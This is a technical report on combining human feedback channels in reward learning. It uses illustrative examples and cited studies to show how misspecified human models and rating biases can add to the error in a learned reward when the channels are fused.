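# Combining kinds of human feedback whose errors differ: when it reduces error in the learned reward and when it adds to it

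## How several kinds of feedback become one reward estimate

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from what that person does and says, then acts on the result. The usual alternative is for an engineer to write the goal as a formula. Engineers often get such formulas wrong, because a measure that tracks success in testing can favour useless or harmful behaviour elsewhere. People show what they want in many ways, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two attempts, giving marks, and stopping something that is going badly. A system that uses several of these kinds of feedback needs a theory of how people produce each one, and every such theory is somewhat wrong. This report examines how the separate errors combine in a single estimate.

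### Reward, policy and regret

Take a navigation app that has to learn how one commuter likes to drive to work. (She and her numbers are an illustration, not data from a study.) She dislikes long trips and she dislikes motorways. One route takes 20 minutes, 15 of them on the motorway; the back road takes 30. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her, for example:

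reward = −(total minutes) − w × (minutes on the motorway)

Her true w is 1, so the motorway route scores −35 and the back road scores −30, which makes the back road better for her. The app has the form of the rule but not the value of w.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, here which way to turn at each junction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of a trajectory (a whole sequence of situations and actions) as the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

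Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. If the app estimates w = 0.5, it scores the motorway at −27.5 and sends her that way, and she loses 5 points of true reward per trip. If it estimates w = 0.9, the estimate is still wrong, but the app picks the back road and the regret is zero. The app's choice changes at w = 2/3. Error in the learned reward and regret are therefore different quantities, and studies of reward learning sometimes report one and sometimes the other.

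### Noisy rationality

The app has to infer w from her choices. If it assumed that she always takes the better route, one careless choice of the motorway would permanently rule out the true value of w. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value.

P(option) = exp(β × reward of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

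The rationality level β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With a gap of 5 points between the routes, the commuter takes the back road half the time at β = 0, 73% of the time at β = 0.2, and more than 99% of the time at β = 1. The formula uses only the product of β and the reward, so with a single kind of feedback, a careful driver with mild preferences looks the same as a careless one with strong preferences.

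Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from maximum entropy. Suppose we know only that a person falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average. The distribution that assumes nothing further, the one with maximum entropy, is the Boltzmann distribution, and each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. This is a decent argument when nothing is known about the pattern of human mistakes, but they do have a pattern. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that most work on learning from human feedback treats people as noisy but unbiased, and that current methods perform badly when people are biased.

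### The likelihoods of four kinds of feedback

A feedback channel is one kind of human input. A human model is an assumed rule for how a person with a given reward function produces feedback in that channel. The model gives a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed feedback if that reward function were the true one. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning jointly from four channels, with a likelihood for each.

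The comparison is the simplest. The person sees two trajectories and names the better one:

P(first preferred) = exp(β R₁) ÷ (exp(β R₁) + exp(β R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two returns. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies much of the training of chatbots on human preferences.

For a demonstration, let Q(s, a) stand for the total reward still obtainable by taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly from then on. The likelihood is a product over every step of the demonstration:

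P(demonstration) = product over steps of [exp(β Q(s, a)) ÷ sum over alternatives b of exp(β Q(s, b))]

Q is defined assuming perfect future play, which is a strong assumption. It means that the demonstrator can see ahead to the end of the task, and that only the choice of the current step is random.

Ratings need a bridge from a continuous quantity to a handful of grades. Baur and colleagues assume that the person forms a noisy impression of the return and reports whichever grade it falls into, with boundaries (cutpoints) ψ₁ < ψ₂ < … between the grades:

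P(grade k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R), with F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

If the commuter's boundaries for four stars are −32 and −28, a trip worth −30 gets four stars with probability 0.76 and five stars with probability 0.12. The boundaries need not be evenly spaced, and the method can estimate them from the data.

A stop is a matter of timing. At each step t, let Δₜ be the gap between the best available action and the one the system took. The chance that a person who has not yet intervened does so at step τ is

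h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ × sum over t ≤ τ of ρ^(τ−t) Δₜ)

where λ measures how unforgiving the person is and ρ how fast old mistakes fade from mind. The likelihood of a stop at τ is h(τ) times the probability of no stop at any earlier step. A run with no stop is informative too, as evidence that the mistakes stayed tolerable.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon and colleagues showed that one method covers most of these formulas, along with spoken instructions, physical corrections, and the state in which people have left a room. To apply it, one specifies the set of options the person chose from and a grounding function, which translates each option into behaviour of the system so that the reward function can score it. One then assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the person is more likely to choose options with higher reward.

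| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Staying put from that moment on, or the rest of the planned trajectory |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the system did, or what the person expected it to do |

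Jeon and colleagues do not include graded ratings among their examples; the closest is reward and punishment. The options are explicit in a comparison, but the system has to guess them in a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

The table also shows a disagreement about how to interpret a stop. Suppose the commuter cancels the app's guidance halfway because she has remembered a nicer road. Under Jeon and colleagues' interpretation, the app should conclude that staying where she is beats finishing the planned route. Under Baur and colleagues' interpretation, it should conclude only that the route was worse than the best one available. The second is closer to the truth here, while the first would suit someone who hits the emergency button on a robot arm. The same button press can support two different rewards because the press alone doesn't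 determine which human model applies.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

Fusion means estimating one reward function from several channels. If the channels are independent once the reward is given, the probability of seeing all the feedback together is the product of the separate likelihoods:

P(all feedback | reward) = P(demonstrations | reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(stops | reward)

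A Bayesian method multiplies this by a prior, which is how plausible each reward function was before any feedback, to get a posterior, which is how plausible it is afterwards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each channel adds its own score, and the estimate is the reward function with the highest total.

Combining kinds of feedback helps when the models of how people give it are correct. Jeon and colleagues let an algorithm request only demonstrations, only comparisons, or whichever of the two it expected to be more informative, in simulated grid worlds with 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. The mixture reached lower regret than demonstrations alone, and took fewer queries to do so than comparisons alone. However, the simulated people answered exactly as the algorithm assumed they would.

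The product assumes that one reward function lies behind every channel, so that the commuter has the same preferences when driving, comparing and rating. It also assumes that each human model is correct, including its value of β. Although the formula needs no hand-set weights between channels, as Baur and colleagues advertise, the noise parameters act as weights. A channel with a higher assumed β has more influence on the result, so errors in fitting β become errors in weighting.

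The product also assumes that the kinds of feedback are independent given the reward. This holds well enough when a designer asks for demonstrations one week and comparisons the next. Jeon and colleagues point out that it fails when a person can use several channels at once, since someone who switches a robot off has also declined to correct it. In their simulations, a robot that took account of the channel not chosen learned more and had lower regret, but it did poorly when the simulated person picked the channel at random. Independence also fails when errors share a cause. If the commuter wrongly believes that the back road floods in winter, that belief affects both her driving and her answers, and the product counts it as two pieces of evidence.

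### How the human models go wrong

Misspecification is a difference between the assumed human model and the person's actual behavior. Some misspecification does little damage, but it becomes a bias when it pushes the inferred reward in the same direction however much data there is.

Demonstrators are often short-sighted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a simulated diner who, on two occasions out of three, passes close to a doughnut shop and eats there. A model without temptation infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the third meal as noise. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the vegetarian café. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to measure the harm from treating various systematically irrational demonstrators as noisily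 rational. The inference could be so poor that it would have been better to ignore the demonstrations and keep the prior.

Ratings depend on the standard the rater has in mind, an effect known as anchoring. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a system for how it did relative to their expectations. If the commuter marked every trip down by the same amount, the estimated cutpoints would shift and absorb the error. But a standard that varies with the route can bias the estimate of w. Suppose she expects −30 from the motorway and −45 from the back road, and rates each trip by how much better or worse it was than she expected. She rates the motorway −5 and the back road +15. The app then estimates w = 2 instead of 1, because the ratings differ by 20 points when the true gap is 5.

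The system may also misjudge what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packets and high prices. In the paper's grid-world simulations, the median regret from such mistakes was zero because the distorted reward usually led to the same behaviour. But mean regret was 2.06, with a worst case near 25, when the robot's list of options included the best one, which the person didn't have, and omitted some that the person did have. The person's choice could then be the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Mean regret was 0.23 when the list included the best option and others the person didn't have,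 but omitted none of the person's own.

### Why more data removes noise and leaves bias

If the commuter with β = 0.2 makes noisy but unbiased choices, she takes the back road on 73% of mornings. If the app is given her β, its estimate of w will usually fall within 0.15 of the true value after 100 trips and within 0.015 after 10,000.

If the driver is short-sighted, she considers only the first half of the motorway stretch when she chooses at the junction, even though she dislikes all of it. She then takes the back road on 38% of mornings, exactly as an unbiased driver with w = 0.5 would. More trips therefore bring the estimate closer to 0.5 rather than to her true w. It lies within about 0.13 of 0.5 after 100 trips and within about 0.013 after 10,000.

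The general result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model's probabilities f match the real ones g:

D(g‖f) = sum over outcomes x of g(x) × log(g(x) ÷ f(x))

The divergence D between two distributions is zero when they agree on every outcome and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) derive what maximum likelihood does when no setting of the model is true. Given independent observations from one source, a unique minimum and some regularity conditions, the estimate converges to the setting with the smallest divergence from the real distribution. For feedback, this setting is the limit reward, whose predictions come closest to what people actually do. If two channels supply fixed shares α and 1 − α of the observations, the same argument shows that the limit reward minimises α × D(first channel) + (1 − α) × D(second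 channel). A channel with nine times as much data as the other therefore has its mismatch weighted nine times as heavily, whether or not it is more reliable.

Closeness here refers to predictions of behaviour. In the short-sighted commuter's case, the divergence at w = 0.5 is exactly zero. The app predicts her morning choices perfectly but still recommends the wrong route, so testing its predictions on those two routes could not reveal the fault. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that slight adversarial biases in the human model can produce arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the reward error grows at most in proportion to the modelling error.

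### Harmful fusion, error amplification and misplaced confidence

Combining channels can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. In harmful fusion, the combined estimate is worse than the best single channel's estimate. Suppose the commuter's demonstrations point to w = 0.5 and her ratings to 0.9, and a weighted average gives the demonstrations three quarters of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.6, which puts her on the motorway at a regret of 5, whereas the ratings alone would have kept her on the back road with no regret. The combined estimate is still nearer the truth than the demonstrations' 0.5, so someone who compared it only with the demonstrations would report a success.

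Error amplification is a worse outcome, in which the combined estimate is further off than the estimate from any channel alone. This cannot happen with a single unknown such as w and likelihoods that each have one peak, because the combined estimate lies between the separate ones. It can happen with two or more unknowns, because each channel may constrain some of them tightly and others loosely, and the combined error depends on the direction and strength with which each channel shifts the estimate.

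When two kinds of feedback share the same error, combining them leaves the estimate where it was and shrinks the uncertainty around it. If the short-sighted commuter also answers 100 comparison questions with the same short-sightedness, both kinds of feedback give an estimate of 0.5, and so does their combination, but the margin narrows from 0.13 to about 0.10. The error is unchanged, but a system that asks for help when it is unsure will now ask less often.

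In an essay on misspecified models in reward learning, Steinhardt and Evans ran a case of this kind with a single channel of feedback. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that she cares about, and she puts it off until the last day. Under a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise, each idle day raises the probability that the task matters less to her than the effort it takes. After six days that probability is very high. When she does the work on the ninth day, the estimate returns roughly to its starting value, because the model can now explain the whole sequence only by assuming a lot of noise. A second model, which allowed for procrastination, never gave a high probability to her not caring about the task.

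## Biased demonstrations combined with anchored ratings

A small example with two unknown weights is enough to show how error amplification comes about. A delivery robot can do two things on its way to a customer's door: cut across the lawn, and sound a loud chime. Customers dislike both equally, and each has a true weight of −0.6. A route's reward is the sum of the weights for what the robot does on it, so keeping to the path in silence scores 0 and doing both things scores −1.2. (The robot and the calculations about it are illustrations, not published results.)

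Two groups of people teach the robot. Demonstrators steer it by remote control at the end of a long shift, and because they are in a hurry, they cross the lawn 60% of the times they could. Raters watch recordings and award stars. Their instructions begin with a sample delivery that includes a chime and is rated five stars. This sample anchors the raters, who then favour a chiming delivery over a silent one 60% of the time.

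Noisily rational people with a weight of −0.6 and β = 1 would do either of these things only 35% of the time. A human model that leaves out the hurry and the anchor can fit the 60% rate only with a weight of +0.4. The hurry doesn't affect how demonstrators use the chime, and the anchor doesn't affect how raters judge lawns, so each kind of feedback still gives the correct value for its other weight. Demonstrations alone therefore give weights of (0.4, −0.6) for the lawn and the chime, in that order, and ratings alone give (−0.6, 0.4).

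### The combined-error formula

Write w for the pair of weights. Near its highest point, the logarithm of a likelihood has roughly the shape of a dome:

log P(demonstrations | w) ≈ constant − ½ (w − w_A)ᵀ H_A (w − w_A)

Here w_A is the pair of weights at the top of the dome, (0.4, −0.6), and H_A is a 2 × 2 information matrix that describes how steeply the dome falls away. A large first entry on its diagonal means that the demonstrations pin down the lawn weight tightly, and a large second entry means the same for the chime. The ratings have their own peak w_B and matrix H_B. Multiplying the likelihoods adds the two domes, and the sum is highest where its slope is zero:

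H_A (w − w_A) + H_B (w − w_B) = 0

Solving for w and subtracting the true weights gives the combined error e in terms of the separate errors, e_A = (1, 0) for the demonstrations and e_B = (0, 1) for the ratings:

e = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (H_A e_A + H_B e_B)

This is an average of the two errors, but the balance between them can differ from feature to feature. Suppose most of the choices in the demonstrations concern the lawn and most of the variation in the ratings concerns the chime, so that H_A and H_B are the diagonal matrices diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9). The demonstrations then supply nine tenths of the information about the lawn, and the ratings supply nine tenths of the information about the chime. The combined error is (0.9, 0.9), so the combined weights are (0.3, 0.3).

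A route that does both things scores −0.2 under the weights learned from demonstrations and −0.2 under the weights learned from ratings, so a robot that had learned from either channel alone would choose the silent path instead. Under the combined weights the same route scores +0.6, so a robot that had learned from both channels would take it, even though its true reward is −1.2.

If the two matrices are swapped, the demonstrations carry little information about the lawn and the ratings carry little about the chime. The combined error shrinks to (0.1, 0.1). In the table, the robot can choose any of the four combinations of lawn and chime.

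| Source of the weights | Lawn | Chime | What the robot does | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 0.4 | −0.6 | Crosses the lawn in silence | 0.6 |
| Ratings alone | −0.6 | 0.4 | Keeps to the path and chimes | 0.6 |
| Combined | 0.3 | 0.3 | Crosses the lawn and chimes | 1.2 |
| Combined, matrices swapped | −0.5 | −0.5 | Keeps to the path in silence | 0 |

Each choice a person makes between two routes adds β² × p(1 − p) × z zᵀ to H, where z is the difference between the routes' features and p is the predicted probability of choosing the first route. A choice between crossing the lawn and going round it has z = (1, 0). It adds about 0.24 to the lawn entry and nothing to the chime entry, so 37 lawn choices and 4 chime choices give a matrix close to diag(9, 1). Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous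 Human Feedback*, analyse comparisons of chatbot answers under a similar linear reward. Their convergence proof requires the answers in each pair to differ, across the data, in every direction of feature space. Otherwise the data would carry no information about some combination of weights. They also assume that the human model is right, which puts the peak at the true weights. Here both peaks are in the wrong place, and a large H gives a wrong peak more influence on the combined estimate.

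The formula is exact for quadratic domes and approximate for others. The approximation is close here. If we treat each rating as a choice between a route and the plain path, the lawn weight is estimated from 37 choices by demonstrators and 4 by raters. Maximising the exact likelihood of those choices also gives 0.30. The formula assumes that the channels are independent given the reward, that the prior is flat, and that both channels measure reward on the same scale. Assuming too high a β for a channel inflates every entry of its H.

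### When the combination amplifies error

Combining the channels amplifies error when each is most informative about the feature on which it is biased. Suppose demonstrations supply a share s of the information about the lawn, and ratings supply the same share s of the information about the chime. The combined weights are then (s − 0.6, s − 0.6). At s = 0.5, an even split, the weights are (−0.1, −0.1) and the robot behaves perfectly, although it would have misbehaved with either channel alone. Above s = 0.6, both weights are positive and the regret jumps to 1.2.

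Combining the channels puts the weights farther from the true ones than either channel does alone only when s is above 0.71, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. If each channel has twice as much information as the other about the feature it gets wrong, the combined weights are (0.07, 0.07). Their distance from the true weights is 0.94, against 1.00 for each channel alone, so someone who measured only error in the weights would report a small improvement even though the regret has doubled.

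Amplification, measured by distance, also requires the channels to distribute their information differently across the reward parameters. If H_B is a multiple of H_A, the combined estimate lies on the line segment between the two peaks, so it can't be further from the truth than the worse peak. Collecting more ratings of the same sort only moves the estimate along that segment.

There are reasons to expect the dangerous arrangement. Hurried demonstrators cut corners and seldom bother with the chime button, so haste both biases their recordings and fills them with choices about lawns. An algorithm that chooses which feedback to request can make matters worse. Jeon and colleagues' algorithm uses a model of the human to work out which feedback would be most informative. If that model leaves out hurry, nothing in it would lead the algorithm to stop requesting demonstrations about lawns.

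The channels' lawn weights differ by 1.0, but a designer could not distinguish that gap from chance. The standard error of a weight is one over the square root of its information, or 0.33 for the demonstrations and 1.0 for the ratings, so the standard error of the difference is 1.05. The imbalance in information that makes the demonstrations dominate also makes the ratings too imprecise to reveal the disagreement. With ten times as much data of both kinds, the gap would be three standard errors and hard to miss. The combined weights would still be (0.3, 0.3), and the designer would have evidence that one channel is wrong about lawns but not which one.

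An error in one feature's weight can also make the combined weight of another feature wrong, even when both channels have that second weight right. Suppose the demonstrators usually do both things or neither, so that their choices reveal more about the sum of the two weights than about either weight. Let H_A have 5 in each diagonal entry and 4 in the others, and let the demonstrations give the correct lawn weight but a wrong chime weight of 0.4. Let the ratings give both weights correctly, with H_B = diag(5, 5). Each channel alone gives a lawn weight of −0.6, but combining them gives −0.36. The ratings pull the chime weight below 0.4, and the lawn weight rises to keep the sum near the value that the demonstrations support.

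### One feature, and errors that cancel

If the lawn is the only feature, the matrices become single numbers h_A and h_B:

e = (h_A e_A + h_B e_B) ÷ (h_A + h_B)

The combined error now lies between the separate errors, as it did for the commuter's w. Biases in opposite directions can cancel, and do so completely when h_A e_A = −h_B e_B.

Suppose hurried demonstrators again put the lawn at +0.4, an error of +1.0, while raters who are keen gardeners put it at −1.0, an error of −0.4. If the ratings carry 2.5 times as much information as the demonstrations, the combined weight is exactly −0.6, the true value. The errors cancel only at this ratio. If the designer collects twice as many demonstrations, and people demonstrate and rate as before, the combined weight moves to −0.38. With ten times the original number, it moves to +0.12 and the robot begins to cross lawns.

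Researchers in the field commonly hope that different kinds of feedback will correct each other. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, list this first among the possible benefits of using several kinds, but note that each kind may carry its own bias. Their simulated people make random errors rather than errors in a constant direction, and they call for studies with human subjects to find realistic values. Random errors tend to average out. Constant errors cancel only if they have opposite signs and a matching balance of information, and a designer who could verify both conditions would already know enough to correct each channel separately.

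### Errors that both channels share

Now let both channels have the same error, so that e_A = e_B. The matrices drop out:

e = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (H_A + H_B) e_A = e_A

No choice of weighting helps, and the calculated uncertainty still shrinks, as it did for the short-sighted commuter, because it depends only on H_A + H_B. Suppose demonstrators and raters are both in a hurry and put the lawn at +0.4, and each channel has an information value of 16. Either channel alone gives a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.89, so a cautious robot that asks before crossing whenever the interval includes zero would still ask. Together they give an interval from 0.05 to 0.75, so the robot stops asking. The true value, −0.6, is 4 standard errors from the estimate with one channel and 5.7 with both.

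In most real cases, the channels would share part of their error and differ in the rest. Because the formula is linear, combining the channels leaves the shared part unchanged and affects only the parts that differ. Agreement between channels is therefore weak evidence that both are right, unless there is some reason to think their errors have separate causes.

When one person supplies both kinds of feedback, a single cause could bias both. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that changes in a rater's state during a session could distort many labels in the same direction, and that the distortion could survive into the trained model. The paper offers a framework for auditing this hypothesis but does not estimate the size of the effect. Software can also be a common cause of error if it shows everyone the same suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder,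 Roy and Kabbara, reports an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations in which suggestions from a language model made people no faster at subjective labelling but more confident in it. A method that weighted annotators by their confidence would then give more weight to labels influenced by the same suggestions.

### Anchoring and order effects in human ratings

Of the robot's two biases, the one in the ratings has much better evidence behind it, while the case for hurried demonstrations is mostly argument. Lindner and El-Assady point out that people find it hard to give near-optimal demonstrations, and they suggest that a novice who demonstrates a task badly might still judge it well. That would be a reason to expect different errors from the two kinds of feedback, but it is not a measurement of either.

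The most controlled test is in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023). Its 246 participants each rated twelve items with a slider. For each item, they saw an interval within which every value was equally likely to be the item's true quality. They earned less the further their rating was from the true quality, so the best rating was always the midpoint. Some participants saw no suggested rating. Others saw a suggestion at the top of the scale, at the bottom, or at their group's average from the previous round. That average was irrelevant because it was for a different item.

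Without a suggestion, people overrated by an average of 2.7% of the interval's width. Suggestions at the top raised this to 5.8% and group averages raised it to 6.9%, both statistically significant increases at the 5% level. Suggestions at the bottom did not lower ratings. Group averages affected ratings only when they were high, adding about 11% of the interval's width. *Visual and Social Anchoring in a Framed Online Rating Experiment* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports the same asymmetry in a later version of the study.

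These effects are modest, but they occurred in a simple task where people knew they were paid for accuracy. The asymmetry matters for reward learning because, if high anchors raise ratings and low anchors have no effect, mixing the two does not cancel the bias. Estimated cutpoints can still absorb a shift that is the same for every item, including the general tendency to give more positive than negative ratings, which *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a known bias. An anchor distorts a weight only when it is correlated with a feature, as the five-star sample is with the chime.

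Earlier items can also act as anchors. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites a study of figure skating in which performing one place later raised a skater's percentile by 2 points on average, in fields of 10 or 20. In the paper's own model, a score depends on the item's position in the sequence and its rank among the items seen so far, so the same performance can earn different marks on different days. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found that the previous item influenced the next label in three crowdsourced datasets, sometimes pulling ratings towards it and sometimes pushing them away. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed the second effect when texts that followed a run of highly subjective ones seemed more objective and got lower scores.

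Showing each rater the items in a different random order turns most of the anchoring bias into noise, but it does not help when the order is part of the design. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when both questions were on one screen, and 33.8% in one of the versions that asked the questions in sequence.

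The change from 40.0% to 33.8% allows a rough check on the robot example. It is a shift of 0.27 in log-odds, the unit of the robot's weights when β = 1, whereas the example assumed a shift of 1.0. With biases of 0.27 and the same matrices, the combined weights would be about (−0.36, −0.36), and the robot would keep to the path and stay silent. The percentages come from tweets rather than deliveries, but the comparison suggests that amplification is most likely to change behaviour when people mind a feature only slightly, and that it would usually not overturn strong preferences.

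Some results suggest even smaller effects. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested whether people who check an AI system's labels form a lasting impression of its accuracy from the first few. After three early errors, the annotators overcorrected slightly more, but the effect was so small that it may be spurious. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the setting closest to the robot. Seven people rated clips of a simulated robot arm, and six rated clips of a simulated hopping robot. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, but robots trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings. This is mild reassurance at best, because there were so few raters and there is no way to tell whether they were biased or wanted something other than what the programmed reward measures.

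### Ratings against comparisons of the same items

If ratings and comparisons had only random errors, enough of each should produce the same ordering of the same items. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Four workers rated each answer by itself from 1 to 7, and four workers compared each pair and could declare a tie. The analysis combined three workers' judgements for each item and converted the ratings into preferences.

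| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Prefer the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both tie | 13.3% |
| One ties, the other has a preference | 45.0% |
| Prefer opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, but three quarters of those disagreements involve a tie on one side, and reversals make up 14% of all pairs. They also found that a fourth worker's comparison agreed with the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. Scoring the table the same way gives 63% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Two verdicts that each pool three people should agree more often than one person agrees with three, so the method of asking probably has some effect. But much of the 60% is the ordinary disagreement found between any two people.

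The design cannot separate the two completely, because 13 workers gave the ratings and a different 13 made the comparisons. It also doesn't establish which features each method favours. According to the paper's summary, raters favoured dense answers and comparers favoured accurate ones, but in its worked example comparers chose an answer for its density and raters marked the same answer down for it. Across the dataset, preferred and rejected answers had the same average length. The robot formula requires a bias in a definite direction on a definite feature. There is good reason to suspect such a bias here, but the evidence doesn't confirm it.

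Later studies varied the annotators less between methods. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts on Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rate 50 paintings on five qualities. After two days' rest, the experts compared 612 pairs of the same paintings. (The paper mistakenly cites Bansal and colleagues as having also used the same annotators for both methods.) Agreement among experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though each could consult reference paintings for every mark. Their average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of their marks at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%.

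Five experts with the same bias would agree perfectly, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested judgements against quality differences created on purpose. A language model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers from one pool judged them. Rankings from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from scores against a detailed list of criteria had one of 0.150. The gap between single judgements was much narrower. A comparison favoured the better answer 67% of the time and a pair of scores did so 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The lawyers scored answers by checking off criteria, so the scores' weaker performance may be partly due to the lists rather than to rating in general.

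Comparisons are biased too, so the problems with ratings are not enough reason for designers to drop them and keep only comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that showing AI judges two answers side by side amplifies unimportant differences such as tone. Comparisons also lack an absolute scale, so they can establish that one painting is better than another but not whether either is good.

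Zhao and colleagues' combination of the two methods resembles the robot example with its matrices swapped. They used comparisons to order the paintings and ratings only to set the scale, taking the ratings from three to six paintings per group on which the experts nearly agreed. Each method therefore had the most influence where its known weakness mattered least. Two procedures for computing the final scores differed by 0.157 points on the five-point scale when these paintings' scores were fixed, and by 0.282 when they were not. Some of that closer agreement is automatic because both procedures used the same fixed scores, and there were no independent true scores to check the results against.

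A test of a combined reward can share the bias of a training channel if it uses that channel. Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained one reward model on an AI system's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a chatbot. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on ratings by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the model trained on ratings did better, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3. If the robot's designers tested its new habits on the same raters, with the same five-star sample at the top of the instructions, the chime would pass the test.

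## Two unbiased channels whose noise levels are set wrong

Hurry and anchoring pushed the delivery robot's weights in a definite direction. A system can also make the milder mistake of misjudging only how noisy people are. That mistake often leaves the ranking of options unchanged when the system uses one kind of feedback, but it can reverse the ranking when the system combines two kinds, even if either kind alone would give the correct one.

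### A reversal from two harmless errors

A travel app is learning what one traveller likes to do on a weekend away. (This example and its calculations are illustrative, not published results.) He values an afternoon at the beach and a visit to a museum equally, at 1 point each, so his true weights are (1, 1). The app learns from itineraries he books himself, which serve as demonstrations, and from his comparisons of ready-made itineraries. He books carelessly because the booking site is cluttered, so his true β for demonstrations is 0.5. He compares itineraries carefully, with a true β of 2. The app assumes β = 1 for both.

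When he books, he chooses a beach afternoon over a free one 62% of the time. With β = 1, that rate implies a weight of 0.5. In comparisons, he picks the itinerary with the extra beach afternoon 88% of the time, which implies a weight of 2. His museum choices give the same weights, so demonstrations alone give (0.5, 0.5) and comparisons alone give (2, 2). Both vectors have the wrong length, but they still rank the options correctly because the ranking depends only on direction, which is right in both.

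Now let most of his bookings concern beaches and most of his comparisons concern museums, with the information matrices diag(9, 1) and diag(1, 9) from the robot example. The combined-error formula then averages the two estimates separately for each feature:

beach weight = (9 × 0.5 + 1 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.65

museum weight = (1 × 0.5 + 9 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.85

The app has to choose between two beach afternoons, with features (2, 0), and one museum visit, with features (0, 1).

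| Source of the weights | Two beach afternoons | One museum visit | Regret of the app's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Combined | 1.3 | 1.85 | 1 |

In effect, the app has scored beaches on one scale and museums on another, then compared the scores directly. As with the robot, more feedback in the same proportions would not help. Measuring the distance to the true weights would not reveal the problem either, because the combined weights are 0.92 away, between the demonstrations' 0.71 and the comparisons' 1.41.

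The formula's quadratic approximation is less accurate here than it was for the robot, because the peaks are far apart. These matrices correspond to about 38 beach and 4 museum choices in the bookings, and about 10 beach and 86 museum choices in the comparisons. Maximising the exact likelihood of those choices gives (0.73, 1.89), and the app still picks the museum.

### When the direction survives

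Write w* for the true weights, and let a and b be the true β divided by the assumed β for demonstrations and comparisons. The separate estimates are a w* and b w*, and the combined estimate is

w = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹ (a H_A + b H_B) w*

If the information matrices are proportional, so that H_B = c H_A, they cancel and the combined weights are w* multiplied by (a + cb) ÷ (1 + c), which has the right direction but the wrong length. With two equal matrices, for example, the traveller's combined weights would be (1.25, 1.25). The direction is right whenever H_A w* and H_B w* point the same way, even if the matrices are not proportional.

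The direction is also unchanged when a = b, whatever the matrices, so the app needs only the correct ratio between the two channels' β values. In the traveller's case, the ranking of the two options reverses once b is more than about 2.4 times a, and the app's error was a factor of 4.

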